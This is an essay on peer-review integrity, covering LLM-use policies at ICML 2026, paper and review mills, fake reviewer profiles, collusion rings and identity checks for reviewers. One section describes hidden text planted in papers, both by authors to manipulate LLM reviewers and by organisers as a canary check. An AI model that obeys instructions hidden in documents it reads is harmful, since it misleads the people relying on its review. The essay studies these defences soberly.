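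Kim and colleagues point out that the policies did change LLM use, so disobedience alone cannot explain the null result. But the permissive policy allowed only limited help from LLMs, and the experiment did not assign anyone to let an LLM judge the paper. Its results therefore provide little evidence about reviews written entirely by an LLM.

Average scores could also stay the same if LLMs made some reviewers harsher and others more lenient, or if reviewers' errors became more alike. The researchers did not measure whether the criticisms were correct. The null result is still useful to organisers choosing between these two policies, because they cannot control how closely reviewers follow the policy they set. They have little reason to expect either policy to change average scores or acceptance rates much.

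### The dispute over hidden instructions

ICML had forbidden authors to insert specially written text into a paper to manipulate LLMs. Its *Peer-review Ethics* calls this prompt injection and allows the conference to reject all of an offending author's submissions. The organisers' instructions would fit that definition if an author had written them, but their purpose was different. An author typically plants such text to get a favourable review, while the organisers asked for two phrases that had no bearing on the verdict.

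Planted text can also lead reviewers to suspect innocent authors. One ICML reviewer wrote on Reddit that they nearly reported a paper for prompt injection before finding similar text in every paper in their batch. The same thing happened at NeurIPS 2026, which used a similar check to enforce its ban on uploading papers to chatbots. Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, initially rejected a paper because he thought its authors had planted the instruction, according to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026). He withdrew the flag after finding hidden text in a second paper. The NeurIPS organisers said they were telling reviewers who noticed the text not to penalise papers for it, but that discussing the check in detail would make it less effective.

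Auer also objected to treating reviewers as suspects, which he thought would damage the trust that peer review depends on. Sara Atito of the University of Surrey called hidden prompts a "poor mechanism" that puts too much blame on reviewers and leaves the larger problems of peer review unsolved. Shah replied that the method was workable and that researchers had shown "overwhelming support" because they were tired of reviewers pasting in AI text without making any effort. Shah helped invent the method, so he may overestimate its support. Agarwal and colleagues argued that strong action against broken agreements protects trust.

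The organisers' argument is fairly strong for reviewers who had explicitly accepted the ban. ICML had also announced in December 2025 that it would use automated tools to detect LLM use. But the false suspicion of authors was avoidable. Organisers could tell all reviewers in advance that papers may contain planted text, without revealing the phrases. At ICML this would probably have had little downside, since the check became public anyway.

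The planted text also affected reviewers who were allowed to upload papers. Under the permissive policy, 2.9% of reviews were flagged, which is nearly 1,000. The organisers took no action over them, but the reviewers may have received some oddly worded sentences because of the conference's planted text.

### Punishing co-authors

Rejecting a paper punishes all its authors, including those who reviewed honestly or did not review. ICML's rules allowed the organisers to reject every submission by a reviewer who broke the LLM policy, but they rejected only those for which that person was the reciprocal reviewer.

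The program chairs had already defended collective penalties for papers that abuse the review process, for example through prompt injection or low-quality AI-generated content. *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, by Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, warned that the conference might reject every paper by anyone who co-wrote an offending paper, even if that person knew nothing about the abuse. It urged research group leaders to be vigilant and work closely with their co-authors.

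That is a better reason to punish co-authors for a bad paper than for a bad review. Co-authors can read their own paper before submitting it, but reviewers must keep the papers they review confidential. Only the reviewer could see which policy they had been assigned, so co-authors might not have known that their colleague was banned from using AI.

Reciprocal reviewing is a stronger argument for the penalty. Each paper uses several reviewers' time, and in return its authors nominate someone to review other papers. If that person hands the work to an LLM after promising not to, the authors have not provided the review they owed. Losing a submission is also a serious deterrent, and ICML had warned reviewers that it could happen.

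A critic quoted in Briefly's *Major conference catches illicit AI use*, a digest of a news report, predicted that the penalties would demotivate reviewers and make them avoid policies that ban AI. This could leave too few reviewers for authors who want the ban, although requiring those authors to follow it themselves provides some protection. Some survey respondents suggested instead barring the individual reviewer from submitting for a year or more. That would spare the co-authors, but a student about to leave the field might fear it much less than losing a current paper.

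## Paper mills, fake reviewers and collusion

A reviewer who pastes an LLM's output into the review form, as some did at ICML, mostly wants to save time and may not care whether the paper gets in. In review fraud, someone arranges the reviews to get a particular paper accepted or particular articles cited.

A paper mill is a business that sells fabricated papers, authorship or favourable reviews. An impersonator reviews papers, usually their own, under another researcher's name. In a collusion ring, researchers arrange to review one another's papers favourably, typically under their real names.

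| Conduct | What is false | What the person usually wants |
|---|---|---|
| Running a paper mill | The research, the list of authors or the review | Money from clients who need publications |
| Impersonating a reviewer | The reviewer's identity | Acceptance of their own paper |
| Joining a collusion ring | The reviewer's impartiality | Acceptance of their own paper, in exchange for a favour |
| Pasting in LLM output | The impression that a person assessed the paper | Less work |

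These differences affect which defences work. An identity check may stop an impersonator, but a member of a collusion ring would pass it. A text detector may catch a lazy reviewer and miss a fraudster who writes unaided.

### How paper mills get papers accepted

A fabricated paper needs an editor or reviewer who will let it through. Richardson, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale*, looked for such people in public records. The journal *PLOS ONE* names the editor who handled each article, so they could count how many of each editor's accepted articles the journal later retracted. They tested whether that count was higher than chance would produce, given how often the journal retracted articles from each year. They ran the same test on articles criticised on PubPeer, a site for comments on published papers. Then they looked for authors whose papers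 went unusually often to the editors these tests flagged.

The tests flagged 45 of 18,329 editors. These 45 had handled 1.3% of the journal's articles but 30.2% of its 702 retracted ones. About 6% of the articles they accepted were retracted, compared with about 0.2% for other editors. The tests selected editors partly for having many retractions, which exaggerates the gap but could hardly account for a thirtyfold difference. More than half of the 45 had also written articles that *PLOS ONE* retracted. Members of one group, active in four countries from 2020 to 2023, sent most of their own submissions to each other. The journal has retracted more than half of the articles this group accepted, in nearly identical notices that cite concerns about authorship, competing interests and peer review.

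Authors can recommend editors, so some repeated pairings are innocent. The method also finds only people whose articles have already attracted complaints, and Richardson and colleagues could identify 8.8% of the journal's authors with certainty. They acknowledge that they cannot tell a commercial mill from an informal group of researchers doing one another favours.

Their other evidence points more clearly to mass production. They grouped 2,213 articles into clusters linked by duplicated images. Articles in the same cluster tended to appear at about the same time and with the same publishers, as we would expect if a mill made papers in batches and could get them into certain journals. Journals had retracted only 34% of the 2,213 articles. The researchers also followed a business whose website guaranteed publication in a list of journals. The list grew from 14 titles in January 2018 to 86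 in March 2024. After a major index dropped several of the journals, the business replaced them with others.

Computing conferences are also affected. Richardson and colleagues applied their test to the proceedings of the IEEE, an engineering society that runs many such conferences, and flagged 183 meetings for "tortured phrases", strange synonyms for technical terms that often appear when software disguises copied text. At least seven conference series that had run for three years or more were flagged every year.

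The study's best-known result is that the number of suspected paper-mill articles doubled every 1.5 years, while retracted articles doubled every 3.3 years and all articles every 15 (yearly growth of about 59%, 23% and 5%). The researchers projected these trends forward from 2020, so the growth predates ChatGPT and LLMs cannot have caused it. But the estimate rests on 32,786 articles that somebody had found suspicious, and people find more fraud when they look harder for it. Richardson and colleagues concede that large-scale fraud may always have existed. Fraud has probably grown quickly, but the 1.5-year figure is a poor basis for a forecast.

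A more recent overview by ISMPP (2026), a society for medical publication professionals, lists fake reviews and complicit insiders at journals among the services for sale. It also cites a report that 10% of cancer publications could be fabricated. Neither item updates the growth estimate.

### The same review, 195 times

In a review mill, a group of reviewers submits near-identical generic reports, usually with requests to cite the members' own articles. María de los Ángeles Oviedo-García, a marketing professor at the University of Seville, uncovered one after noticing an oddly worded citation request in a published review. According to Chemistry World, she found 85 similar reports in 23 journals from the publisher MDPI, dated August 2022 to October 2023. The reports shared a structure and typing errors, and the ten reviewers had all worked together at some point.

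The psychologist Dorothy Bishop reproduces some of the comments in her blog post *Trouble at t' (review) mill* (deevybee, 2025). In one, the reviewer tells the authors to rewrite their title because it "is not impressive". In others, reviewers ask for fewer keywords, more scientific findings in the abstract and citations of two recent articles. These criticisms are unanchored, since they would fit almost any paper in any subject.

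In *Gaming the peer review system* (2026), Oviedo-García, René Aquarius and Bishop later documented a larger network in gynaecological oncology. They started from one suspicious review and searched the web for its stock phrases. They found 195 reports on 170 articles, and 186 of the reports suggested citing work by a member of the network. A total of 142 articles went on to cite the suggested work. To check whether the phrases were normal in the field, the team examined 59 reviews of the same articles by other people and found that stock text and citation requests were rare. Five members of the network also had editorial roles.

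The articles appeared between February 2019 and July 2025, according to Retraction Watch's *Review mill in Italy targeting ob-gyn journals, researchers allege*. The network was therefore active more than three years before ChatGPT was released, and copying and pasting was enough to produce its reviews. The evidence shows that members gained citations, but not that anyone paid them.

Authors have an obvious reason to add the citations a reviewer demands, because their paper might be rejected if they refuse. *Are peer reviewers influenced by their work being cited?* cites a survey in which 23% of authors said a reviewer had required unnecessary references to the reviewer's own work. It also quotes a 2024 article whose authors added 13 references at the reviewers' insistence, "although they are completely irrelevant to the present work".

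All these discoveries depended on journals that publish their reviews. For *The world's laziest peer reviewer*, Richardson (2025) downloaded more than 250,000 review documents from six such journals and searched them for phrases like "only for a matter of consistency". With Oviedo-García, he has catalogued 104 articles since 2021 with at least one report from what appears to be another mill. Most journals keep their reviews private, so only the publisher could search them this way.

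Some publishers now check reviews for duplicated text. Holst (2026) reports in *New IOP Publishing tool detects duplicate peer reviews* that IOP Publishing has checked about half a million reports dating back to 2020 and found nearly 2,500, or about 0.5%, in which more than 60% of the text closely matched other reviews. In *Evidence of Use of Template-Based Peer Review Reports*, Labbé, Hubert and colleagues examined 148,159 reports, including some from conferences on language processing, and found that between 0.5% and 1.3% were highly similar to another, depending on the collection. Not all of this is fraud, since an honest reviewer may reuse a personal template. But neither search would find a mill that varied its wording.

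Repairing the damage can be hard on innocent authors. MDPI promised in February 2024 to provide updates on its investigation. Seventeen months later, deevybee checked 84 of the affected articles and found no action on 46, a notice of investigation on 13 and a correction on 23. For the other two, the publisher had only removed the tab that displayed the reviews. Corrections usually deleted the bad review. If that left an article with only one review, the journal had to find another reviewer, who sometimes wanted substantial changes to an article accepted two or three years earlier.

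### Fake profiles on OpenReview

OpenReview is a nonprofit platform that more than 2,000 conferences and workshops, including most of the leading AI conferences, use to manage reviewing. *Identity Theft in AI Conference Peer Review* (Shah, Bok and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenReview staff found 94 reviewer profiles with fake identities during investigations in early 2024 and April 2025. Some of the profiles were for more senior roles that oversee other reviewers.

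The dishonest researchers posed as other, well-qualified researchers and tried to get assigned to papers they had submitted under their own names. If they succeeded, they could recommend accepting their own work, a valuable advantage at conferences that accept only 15% to 25% of submissions. Shah and colleagues say the investigations took a great deal of staff time, but do not report how many papers were accepted this way or what first made the staff suspicious. The number of culprits is also unclear, but it is probably below 94 because some people had created several profiles.

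All 94 profiles had a confirmed email address, meaning that somebody had clicked a link OpenReview sent there. In 92 cases the address belonged to a reputable university, and in the other two to an institution that no longer existed. But a click shows only that the person can read mail sent to that address, not that they are the researcher in the profile. Universities do not always check that the name in an address matches the user's.

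Checking qualifications did not help either. Organisers who looked up the reviewer's publications would have found a suitable record, because the impersonator had taken the identity of a real researcher. Many conferences also reuse their reviewer lists from year to year, so an impersonator who goes unnoticed once may be invited again.

### Why bids do not give a ring away

Conferences often let reviewers bid on the papers they would like to review, then assign papers by combining the bids with a measure of how closely each paper resembles the reviewer's past work. Members of a collusion ring can exploit this by bidding on one another's papers.

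In *On the Detection of Reviewer-Author Collusion Rings From Paper Bidding*, Jecmen, Shah and colleagues (2024) tested whether organisers could find the trace that collusive bidding ought to leave. They used real bids from a 2021 AI conference with 526 papers, and a larger set of artificial bids modelled on NeurIPS 2016. Assuming all the original bidders were honest, they planted rings of different sizes in the data. They then ran several algorithms designed to find groups with unusually many bids on one another's work, including one that had caught fake followers on Twitter.

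Small rings escaped detection. When ten colluders bid on all of one another's papers, the best algorithm's list of suspects overlapped with the true ring by only 31% on average, measured as the number of people in both groups divided by the number in either. Rings that no algorithm detected could get a member assigned to review up to 30% of their papers in the first dataset and 24% in the second. Up to 54% of the colluders in the first dataset and 35% in the second had at least one paper reviewed by a fellow member.

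Detection is hard because honest reviewers form similar groups. Five people who work on the same narrow problem will want to read one another's papers, and they are also the best qualified to review them. An algorithm strict enough to catch every ring would also flag many of these honest reviewers. Nobody has reliable records of how real colluders behave, so the planted rings are only guesses. The percentages may not carry over to actual conferences.

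Some conferences have abolished bidding, but *Vulnerability of Text-Matching in ML/AI Conference Reviewer Assignments to Collusions* (Hsieh, Raghunathan and Shah, 2024) showed that colluders can manipulate the text comparison too. The platform concerned has since added safeguards. Organisers can also make assignments partly random, which reduces colluders' chances of reviewing each other's papers without requiring anyone to identify them, but sends some papers to less suitable reviewers. This is a bigger problem for conceptual alignment research than for most fields because it has few suitable reviewers. An algorithm that uses only bids would also have difficulty distinguishing these specialists from a collusion ring.

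### What LLMs change and what they leave alone

Repeated text used to expose peer-review fraud. Day (2022), in *Exploratory analysis of text duplication in peer-review reveals peer-review fraud*, compared 218,204 reviewer comments on submissions to SAGE journals. He looked for comments shared by different reviewer accounts, especially those with the same mistakes, since two strangers are unlikely to write the same sentence with the same error. Among 62,794 accounts, he found a cluster of 47 that he believes a paper mill controlled. These accounts had reviewed 77 articles, and editors had already suspected that some of the manuscripts came from a mill.

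Day warned that fraudsters could escape his method by making every comment unique. That took some effort in early 2022, but it now takes almost none, because an LLM can write a hundred differently worded reviews that each discuss the submitted paper's tables and recommend the same three articles. The share of duplicate reviews that publishers find could therefore fall while fraud increases. AI detectors would not help much, because so many ordinary reviewers use LLMs, even under a ban, that a flag is weak evidence of fraud.

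Evidence that does not depend on a review's wording should still be useful when reviews are machine-written. A mill that exists to collect citations must still name the articles it wants cited, so a publisher can count how often a group of reviewers recommends the same people's work, however varied the prose. The search for suspicious editors at *PLOS ONE* did not use the text of reviews.

A fraudster still needs an account that the venue trusts, an assignment to the right paper and a motive. *Identifying fabricated networks within authorship-for-sale enterprises* argues that complicit reviewers are probably scarce, because joining a journal's trusted pool takes time. LLMs therefore help less where access is harder to get. Suppose that getting a false profile assigned to the right conference paper takes 20 hours and writing a convincing review takes two. An LLM that writes the review saves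 only 9% of the work. If opening a forum account takes five minutes and writing a convincing comment takes 55, the same LLM saves about 90%. These times are invented, but the contrast is realistic because anyone with a forum account can comment without an assignment.

Large conferences lie somewhere in between. They must recruit thousands of reviewers within weeks, so a fake reviewer can get in more easily than at a journal whose editor knows the reviewers. In an interview relayed by Mapping Ignorance's *Organized scientific fraud is on the rise*, Richardson said that a system unable to handle existing fraud is certainly not ready for generative AI. He was talking about the whole scientific literature, but his point also applies to reviewer recruitment.

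### Whether alignment research offers the same rewards

None of these investigations looked specifically for paid reviews, impersonation or collusion in the review of alignment research, and none reports a case. The studies of mills concentrate on biomedicine, and Shah and colleagues do not break down the 94 profiles by research topic, so papers on AI safety could have been involved. The lack of a known case is therefore only weak evidence that there are none.

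Paper mills probably have the least to gain. Their clients need publications because employers or examiners count them. Richardson and colleagues cite a survey of medical residents in southwest China in which 46.7% reported buying or selling papers, having others write papers for them, or writing papers for others. In alignment, much influential work never appears in a journal, and a long list of obscure publications would impress few people. Mills also seem to favour particular topics. In some areas of RNA research, journals retracted about 4% of the articles from the worst years, compared with about 0.1% for research on the gene-editing tool CRISPR. The worst-affected areas include much formulaic work, which is easy to imitate. A study that runs a standard safety test on another model might therefore suit a mill quite well, but an essay on the foundations of agency would not.

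Jobs are a stronger motive. Fellowships such as MATS turn away most applicants, and a paper at NeurIPS or ICML presumably helps an application. Someone who submits alignment work there has the same reason as any other author to impersonate a reviewer or join a collusion ring. But references seem to count for more than papers at MATS, so a dishonest applicant might do better to fake a reference. Shah and colleagues warn that recommendation letters may be open to similar impersonation.

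Grants and reputation give researchers reasons both to fake approval of their work and to avoid doing so. Funders may rely on what reviewers and forum commenters think of a piece of work. A researcher with several forum accounts could praise their own post from each one, and LLMs make it easy to give every account its own style. But funders in a small field often know the people involved, and anyone they caught would have few other funders to turn to. That probably deters established researchers more than newcomers, who have less to lose.

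An AI company could benefit if reviewers accepted its claim that a model is safe, or if hostile comments discredited a critic's paper. Far more money may depend on this than on one researcher's career, and most of the fraud described so far involved no comparable interest. The car industry provides a precedent. Retraction Watch reports that a consultant who had testified for carmakers in asbestos lawsuits reviewed a 2016 paper concluding that asbestos does not increase the risk of cancer, and did not tell the journal about his testimony. The journal considered its review process sound, but two outside experts thought his undisclosed ties should worry it.

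The consultant used his own name and may have believed everything he wrote, so neither an identity check nor a text detector would have flagged him. His ties were discovered because a lawyer questioned him under oath. An alignment journal cannot put reviewers under oath, but it can ask each of them in writing about employment, consulting and investments in AI companies. A reviewer who hid such a tie would then be making a false statement that others could later expose.

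## Verifying who reviewers and commenters are

Identity verification means checking that an account belongs to the person it names. The consultant who reviewed the asbestos paper would have passed this check, and a careful reader who posts under a pseudonym would fail it. The table lists several other things a venue may want to know about an account, each of which can be true when the next is false.

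| What a venue might establish | How it can be true while the next one is false |
|---|---|
| The account belongs to the person it names | A professor confirms her account, then lets an AI agent post from it |
| A human controls the account | A student writes all the posts on six accounts |
| That human has no other account | An enthusiast with a single account cannot follow the mathematics |
| The human is competent to judge the work | A specialist pastes in an LLM's review without opening the paper |
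| The human read the work | – |

Authors probably care most about competence and reading. Most checks concern names and duplicate accounts, because these leave records that a platform can inspect.

### Email addresses and researcher records

Most platforms first email a link to the new user. If the address belongs to a university or company, clicking the link shows that the user, or somebody they know, has access to an email account there. This check did not stop the people behind the 94 fake profiles on OpenReview, many of whom had created an email alias resembling another researcher's name. Shah and colleagues want universities to watch for such aliases and to let outside platforms confirm who owns an address.

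ORCID gives researchers a permanent identifier and a page that lists their work, but it does not verify their identity or prevent them from registering twice. An ORCID record is better evidence when somebody else has added to it, such as a university confirming that the person works there. Shah and colleagues suggest having reviewers log in through ORCID, so that the platform can compare their identifier with the one attached to their earlier papers. An impersonator can copy a publication list but cannot easily log in as its owner. This check would require computer science publishers to use ORCID more than they do now. A simpler version checks whether the reviewer's earlier papers came from the same email address or platform account. Passing either check is fairly good evidence of who the reviewer is and some evidence of competence, but neither check helps with newcomers who have published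 nothing.

According to *Signing up for OpenReview*, a profile with an email address from a listed institution becomes active at once, while one with a public address such as Gmail can wait up to two weeks for a moderator. Applicants should also supply a homepage that shows their name, affiliation and email address. Independent researchers may register, and *Expediting Profile Activation* advises people without an institutional address to put their career details on that homepage. OpenReview blocks some duplicate accounts by refusing a link that another account already uses. ECCV's *How to Complete Your OpenReview Profile* states that everyone taking part in the computer vision conference's 2026 review process, including authors, must have a completed profile.

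The fast route still depends on the kind of email address that 92 of the 94 fake profiles used. OpenReview has adopted several of Shah and colleagues' recommendations, so it may catch some impersonators by other means. Those recommendations include looking closely at profiles created just before a deadline and comparing IP addresses or browser details across accounts.

### What publishers check

Journal publishers have been working on a common approach to identity checks through their trade association, STM. It set up a group in late 2023, published a report in October 2024 and proposed a verification framework in March 2025, according to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Moving from Identifier to Identity for Researchers* (2026), written by a member of the group. Under the framework, described in STM's *New digital identity framework aims to strengthen research integrity in scholarly publishing*,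 a journal first assesses how much harm a false identity could do. It then offers people several ways to prove who they are, judges how much to trust the evidence, and acts on the result. For instance, a journal might accept any working email address from an author but ask for a university login from a reviewer the author suggested.

In *Trusted Identity in Academic Publishing*, Northover calls the framework's recommendations "ideas for discussion" and lets publishers and the makers of editorial software decide whether to adopt them.

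Some editorial software already screens automatically for fraudulent reviewer accounts. The founders of the Alignment Journal mention two such tools, Editorial Manager's Identity Confidence Check and ScholarOne's Unusual Activity Detection. Such screening can flag unusual accounts, but it cannot establish who is behind them. For example, two accounts that share an IP address may belong to one person or to two honest students in the same office. Publishers disclose little about how their integrity tools work, so outsiders cannot tell how often the tools mistake one case for the other.

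Bugcrowd runs programmes that pay outsiders to report security flaws. Its *Verifying Your Identity* requires researchers to upload a passport or similar document and take a live selfie before they can submit reports to its managed programmes. Bugcrowd introduced the rule to reduce poor reports from new or rotating accounts, a problem that peer review shares. The check makes it hard to open a second account or use a false name, but it doesn't show that the person who took the selfie will write the reports.

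### Vouching by people

arXiv, the largest preprint server, asks its existing authors to vouch for new ones. Until January 2026, an email address from a reputable institution was enough for a first submission. Since 21 January, first-time submitters have needed an endorsement from an established arXiv author in their field, Jones (2026) reports. The rules for mathematics show what remains of the automatic route. According to *Math Endorsement*, an account may receive automatic endorsement if its owner has an institutional address and has also claimed a paper that a co-author submitted earlier.

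An endorser is supposed to know the newcomer or look at the paper, but does not have to read it in detail or check that it is correct. Endorsement is therefore decent evidence that the newcomer is a real person with some knowledge of the field, though the strength of that evidence depends on how careful the endorser is. Monperrus, who endorses strangers, asks for the full draft and runs it through an automated AI review to screen out papers that are clearly not ready. That may well be more thorough than most endorsements, but part of the vouching then comes from a model.

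Shah and colleagues recommend vouching for new reviewers too, as long as misconduct has consequences for the person who vouched. Otherwise a friend can vouch for an impersonator at no risk. But harsh penalties would make people vouch only for their own students and colleagues, which would disadvantage outsiders.

Forum moderators mostly judge the text. LessWrong's moderators review newcomers' first contributions and can reject them, and they also run posts through an AI detector. A moderator who knows the subject can often tell whether a comment engages with the paper, which an email check can't do. But approval doesn't establish the writer's name or how many accounts they have. It is also based on what a newcomer has written so far, so someone could write a good first comment by hand and use an LLM for the rest.

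### Proving personhood without giving a name

Bugcrowd asks for a name mainly to make sure that each person has one account. Personhood credentials separate these two aims. They let someone prove to a website that they are a real person with no other account there, without revealing who they are. One design works as follows:

1. An issuer, such as a government office, checks that the applicant is a real person who does not already have a credential.
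2. The applicant's phone creates a long secret number, and the issuer signs it digitally without seeing it.
3. When the person joins a website, the phone computes a code from the secret and the website's name: code = *H*(secret, website).
4. The phone sends the code along with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the issuer signed the secret behind the code but does not reveal the secret.

*H* is a one-way function, so nobody can compute the secret from the code. The same person always gets the same code on LessWrong, so the site can refuse a second account or keep a banned person from returning. That person would have a different code on OpenReview, so the two sites could not match the accounts by comparing codes. Even the issuer could not tell which accounts the person had opened.

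This protects privacy much better than a database of passports, but it has gaps. People can sell or lend their credentials. If a credential cost $50 on the black market (an invented price), twenty false accounts would cost $1,000, which would deter most people with a grudge but not a company with a product to defend. If a forum accepted credentials from three issuers that did not compare records, one person could open three accounts. A holder can also let an AI agent post from the account, so the credential is better evidence that each person has only one account than that a human writes the comments.

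OpenReview and arXiv do not ask for such a credential at sign-up. Its practical value for peer review will remain uncertain until researchers test one on a forum or at a conference.

### Limiting how much each person can submit

A venue can also leave its users unidentified and limit how much each of them submits. dshr explains in *Flooded Zones Part 1* (2026) that flooding works when it takes less effort to make a submission than to check it. One remedy is "effort balancing", which requires the person making a request to do more work than the person answering it. For example, a forum might require every critic to quote the passage they object to and explain how to check the objection. But an LLM can now do that work too, so limiting the number of submissions per user is more dependable.

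arXiv introduced such a limit on 1 October 2026. A submitter may send in two papers per calendar month and have three active submissions at a time, Gault (2026) reports. Moderators could already restrict unusually prolific submitters at their own discretion. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, describes the new rule as a "stopgap" while arXiv improves its moderation and works out how authors should use AI. arXiv received 40,363 submissions that September, almost twice as many as two years earlier, and they generated nearly 9,000 support tickets.

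Submissions rose again after the cap, to a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). But October has one more day than September, and submissions per day rose by only about 1%, compared with average growth of nearly 3% a month over the previous two years. Submissions also vary with the time of year, so one month of data is too little to show whether the cap slowed them.

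The monthly submission total is a poor measure of the cap's effect. If everyone kept to two papers, at least 21,000 accounts must have submitted something in October, and most of them may never have wanted to submit more. The cap is meant to stop a few people from taking up most of the moderators' time. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault that "a relatively small proportion of authors" submitted many low-quality papers and so delayed everyone else's. To show whether the cap works, arXiv would have to publish how much time moderators now spend on those authors and how long other papers wait.

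A year earlier, arXiv's co-founder, Paul Ginsparg, had told Data & Society that the surge came mainly from new submitters, not from long-standing authors who had changed their habits. His account would support requiring endorsements, whereas Dietterich's supports a cap. Both could be right if some newcomers are very prolific, or if the January endorsement rule changed who submits.

People can get around the cap in at least two ways. It applies only to the person who submits a paper, so members of a large collaboration can take turns submitting, as the blogger telescoper (2026) points out. Someone with five accounts could also submit ten papers a month. arXiv allows only one account per person, and *Author Registration* warns that misrepresenting one's identity can lead to permanent suspension, but how well the cap works depends on how well arXiv finds duplicate accounts. Endorsement helps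 because each extra account may need its own endorser.

Avasthi (2026) objects that arXiv has tied the amount of science it accepts to how many hours its volunteers have. Rejected submissions count towards arXiv's submission limit, and a researcher whose AI tools produce four good results in a month has to hold two back. This is a real drawback, though arXiv is in fact short of moderators' hours. A venue could reduce the problem by raising the limit for people whose earlier submissions held up well. A forum could limit comments from new accounts in the same way.

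### Four cases

The table gives a rough judgement of how each scheme would handle four people: an impersonator, someone with many accounts, an expert with a verified name who pastes in LLM output, and an anonymous newcomer whose objection is correct.

| Scheme | Stops the impersonator? | Stops many accounts? | Stops the expert's LLM text? | Lets the newcomer in? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any confirmed email | No | No | No | Yes |
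| Institutional email | Not if they can create an alias | Partly | No | Only by giving up anonymity |
| ORCID record alone | No | No | No | Only with a name |
| Login tied to earlier papers | Usually | Usually | No | No |
| OpenReview profile | Sometimes | Partly | No | Only with a name, perhaps after two weeks |
| Publishers' account screening | Sometimes | Sometimes | No | Usually, though a new account may look suspicious |
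| STM's framework | Depends on the check chosen | Depends on the check chosen | No | Depends on the check chosen |
| arXiv-style endorsement | Often | Makes each one harder to get | No | Only if someone will vouch for them |
| Moderator approval | No | No | Only if the text is poor | Yes, if the moderator sees its value |
| Passport and selfie | Usually | Usually | No | Only by identifying themselves to the platform |
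| Personhood credential | No, unless it is tied to a name | Usually | No | Yes, if they can get one |
| Limit on volume | No | Only if accounts are hard to get | Reduces the amount | Yes |

Identity checks do almost nothing to stop a real expert from submitting a machine-written review, because the expert's identity and credentials are genuine. They may even make the problem worse, since an editor who sees a verified specialist's name has less reason to read the review closely. ICML knew who its reviewers were, and 506 of them still used LLMs after agreeing not to.

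The checks that work best against fraud are also the ones that do newcomers the most harm. If a newcomer's objection is anchored, readers can test it without knowing who wrote it, so the venue gains little by asking for a passport and may deter the newcomer from submitting the objection. A venue that worries about one person posing as many could ask for a personhood credential instead. It would need a login tied to earlier papers, or something equally strong, only when it gives weight to a particular researcher's name.

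### The case against strict checks

A platform that holds reviewers' identities can expose them, as OpenReview did in November 2025. A bug let outsiders look up the names of anonymous reviewers. They scraped details for more than ten thousand ICLR papers, 45% of the conference, and circulated them online, according to a conference statement quoted by aritang in *Another vivid example*. Some people then posted reviewers' names beneath their reviews. ICLR received reports that people may have known of the bug since 11 November, about two weeks before OpenReview fixed it, and warned that harassment or collusion could have happened at any point in the discussion period.

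The leak also affected people at other venues. ACL Rolling Review (ARR), which organises reviewing for conferences on language processing, found nine papers for which someone had obtained the identity of an area chair or senior area chair. *Statement from ARR and EACL 2026 Organizers re OpenReview data leakage* says that ARR replaced these chairs, partly to protect them from retaliation. ARR had no evidence that the papers' authors were responsible for the breach. Reviewers at these venues had given the organisers their names on the understanding that authors would not see them.

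Reprisal is a particular worry in alignment because the field is small. Someone who doubts a company's safety claims may work there, hope to work there, or depend on a funder that supports it. If they have to post under their real name, they may well keep quiet.

Strict checks also exclude people without an institutional affiliation. Shah and colleagues found that a surprising number of suitable reviewers had no institutional email address, and that others strongly preferred not to use theirs. In *Open Letter* (2026), an independent researcher complains that arXiv's endorsement rule disadvantages outsiders. The researcher reports disclosing a disability and asking for an accommodation, to which arXiv replied "we cannot make exceptions". The letter gives only one side of the dispute, but the rule does favour people who already know an arXiv author. Such a rule would harm the Alignment Journal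 more than an ordinary physics journal, because the Alignment Journal aims to connect academic, industry and independent researchers.

Pseudonymous writers have also contributed a good deal to alignment. In 2020, a blogger known as nostalgebraist introduced the "logit lens" on LessWrong, a way of turning a language model's internal state at each layer into a guess at the next word. Interpretability researchers adopted it, and they could test it on a model without knowing the author's name. Gwern, whose rules on LLM text resemble Raemon's argument, is another long-standing pseudonymous writer. Both have public records that readers can judge, so a real-name rule would have given readers little extra information and might have kept either writer away.

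Supporters of verification can answer some of these objections. STM's framework offers several ways to prove an identity, partly so that people without a university login can take part. STM reports that Hylke Koers, chief information officer of STM Solutions, has said checks should respect privacy and not exclude legitimate contributors. OpenReview's slower route lets independent researchers register. Its two-week wait is tolerable for someone who registers well before a conference deadline, but it would make the route useless for a forum discussion that lasts three days.

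The most common compromise is for the platform to verify people's identities but hide their names from readers. Conferences already do this with reviewers, which lets an editor check for conflicts of interest and ban someone who cheats, while an author who dislikes the review cannot retaliate. The OpenReview leak is a serious objection to this arrangement, mainly for platforms that keep names and reviews together. A forum that needs only to stop duplicate accounts could check an identity document once, store a code and delete the rest, so a later leak would reveal much less.

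A journal cannot go that far, because it has to know where its reviewers work. Someone who reviews an AI company's safety paper might hold shares in the company, and a personhood credential would hide that. The case for knowing names is therefore much stronger for reviewers, who help decide whether a paper is accepted, than for commenters, who can only try to persuade.

Some commenters may want to stay anonymous but still tell readers something about themselves, such as where they work. If an employee writes "our monitoring does not work this way" from an unknown account, readers have little reason to believe it. A moderator could confirm where the employee works and add a note saying so. In a small field, the note would have to be vague to keep the employee anonymous. "Works at a large AI company" might fit thousands of people, but "works on monitoring at" a named company might fit only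 a dozen, and the employee's manager would know all of them.

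## Making reviewers answerable for what they write

A commenter can post a false claim and never return to the thread, even if a moderator has confirmed who employs them. Reviewers are accountable only if someone can ask them to defend a criticism and they gain or lose something depending on how good the criticism was.

Knowing who a reviewer is doesn't guarantee accountability. ICML knew its reviewers' identities, but a reviewer who got a sound paper rejected for a bad reason would usually have lost nothing by it. A pseudonymous blogger with ten years of posts may be more accountable, because readers can question them and remember the answers.

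Avoiding AI doesn't make reviewers accountable either. A reviewer who used an LLM throughout, checked each point and will defend it is more accountable than one who wrote every word unaided and ignores the authors' reply. ICML rejected papers because reviewers had broken a promise about LLMs, and did not judge the quality of their reviews. ICLR's plan to drop reviewers whom area chairs repeatedly flag for poor work comes closer to accountability, since the penalty depends on that quality.

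### The Alignment Journal so far

The most developed attempt to build accountability into alignment review is the Alignment Journal, which began inviting selected authors to submit around September 2026. Its eight senior editors set policy, hear appeals, and usually recruit an action editor to run the review of each paper. The journal planned to open submissions to everyone in October, but there seems to be no public confirmation that it has. Most of what follows therefore describes plans that have had little testing.

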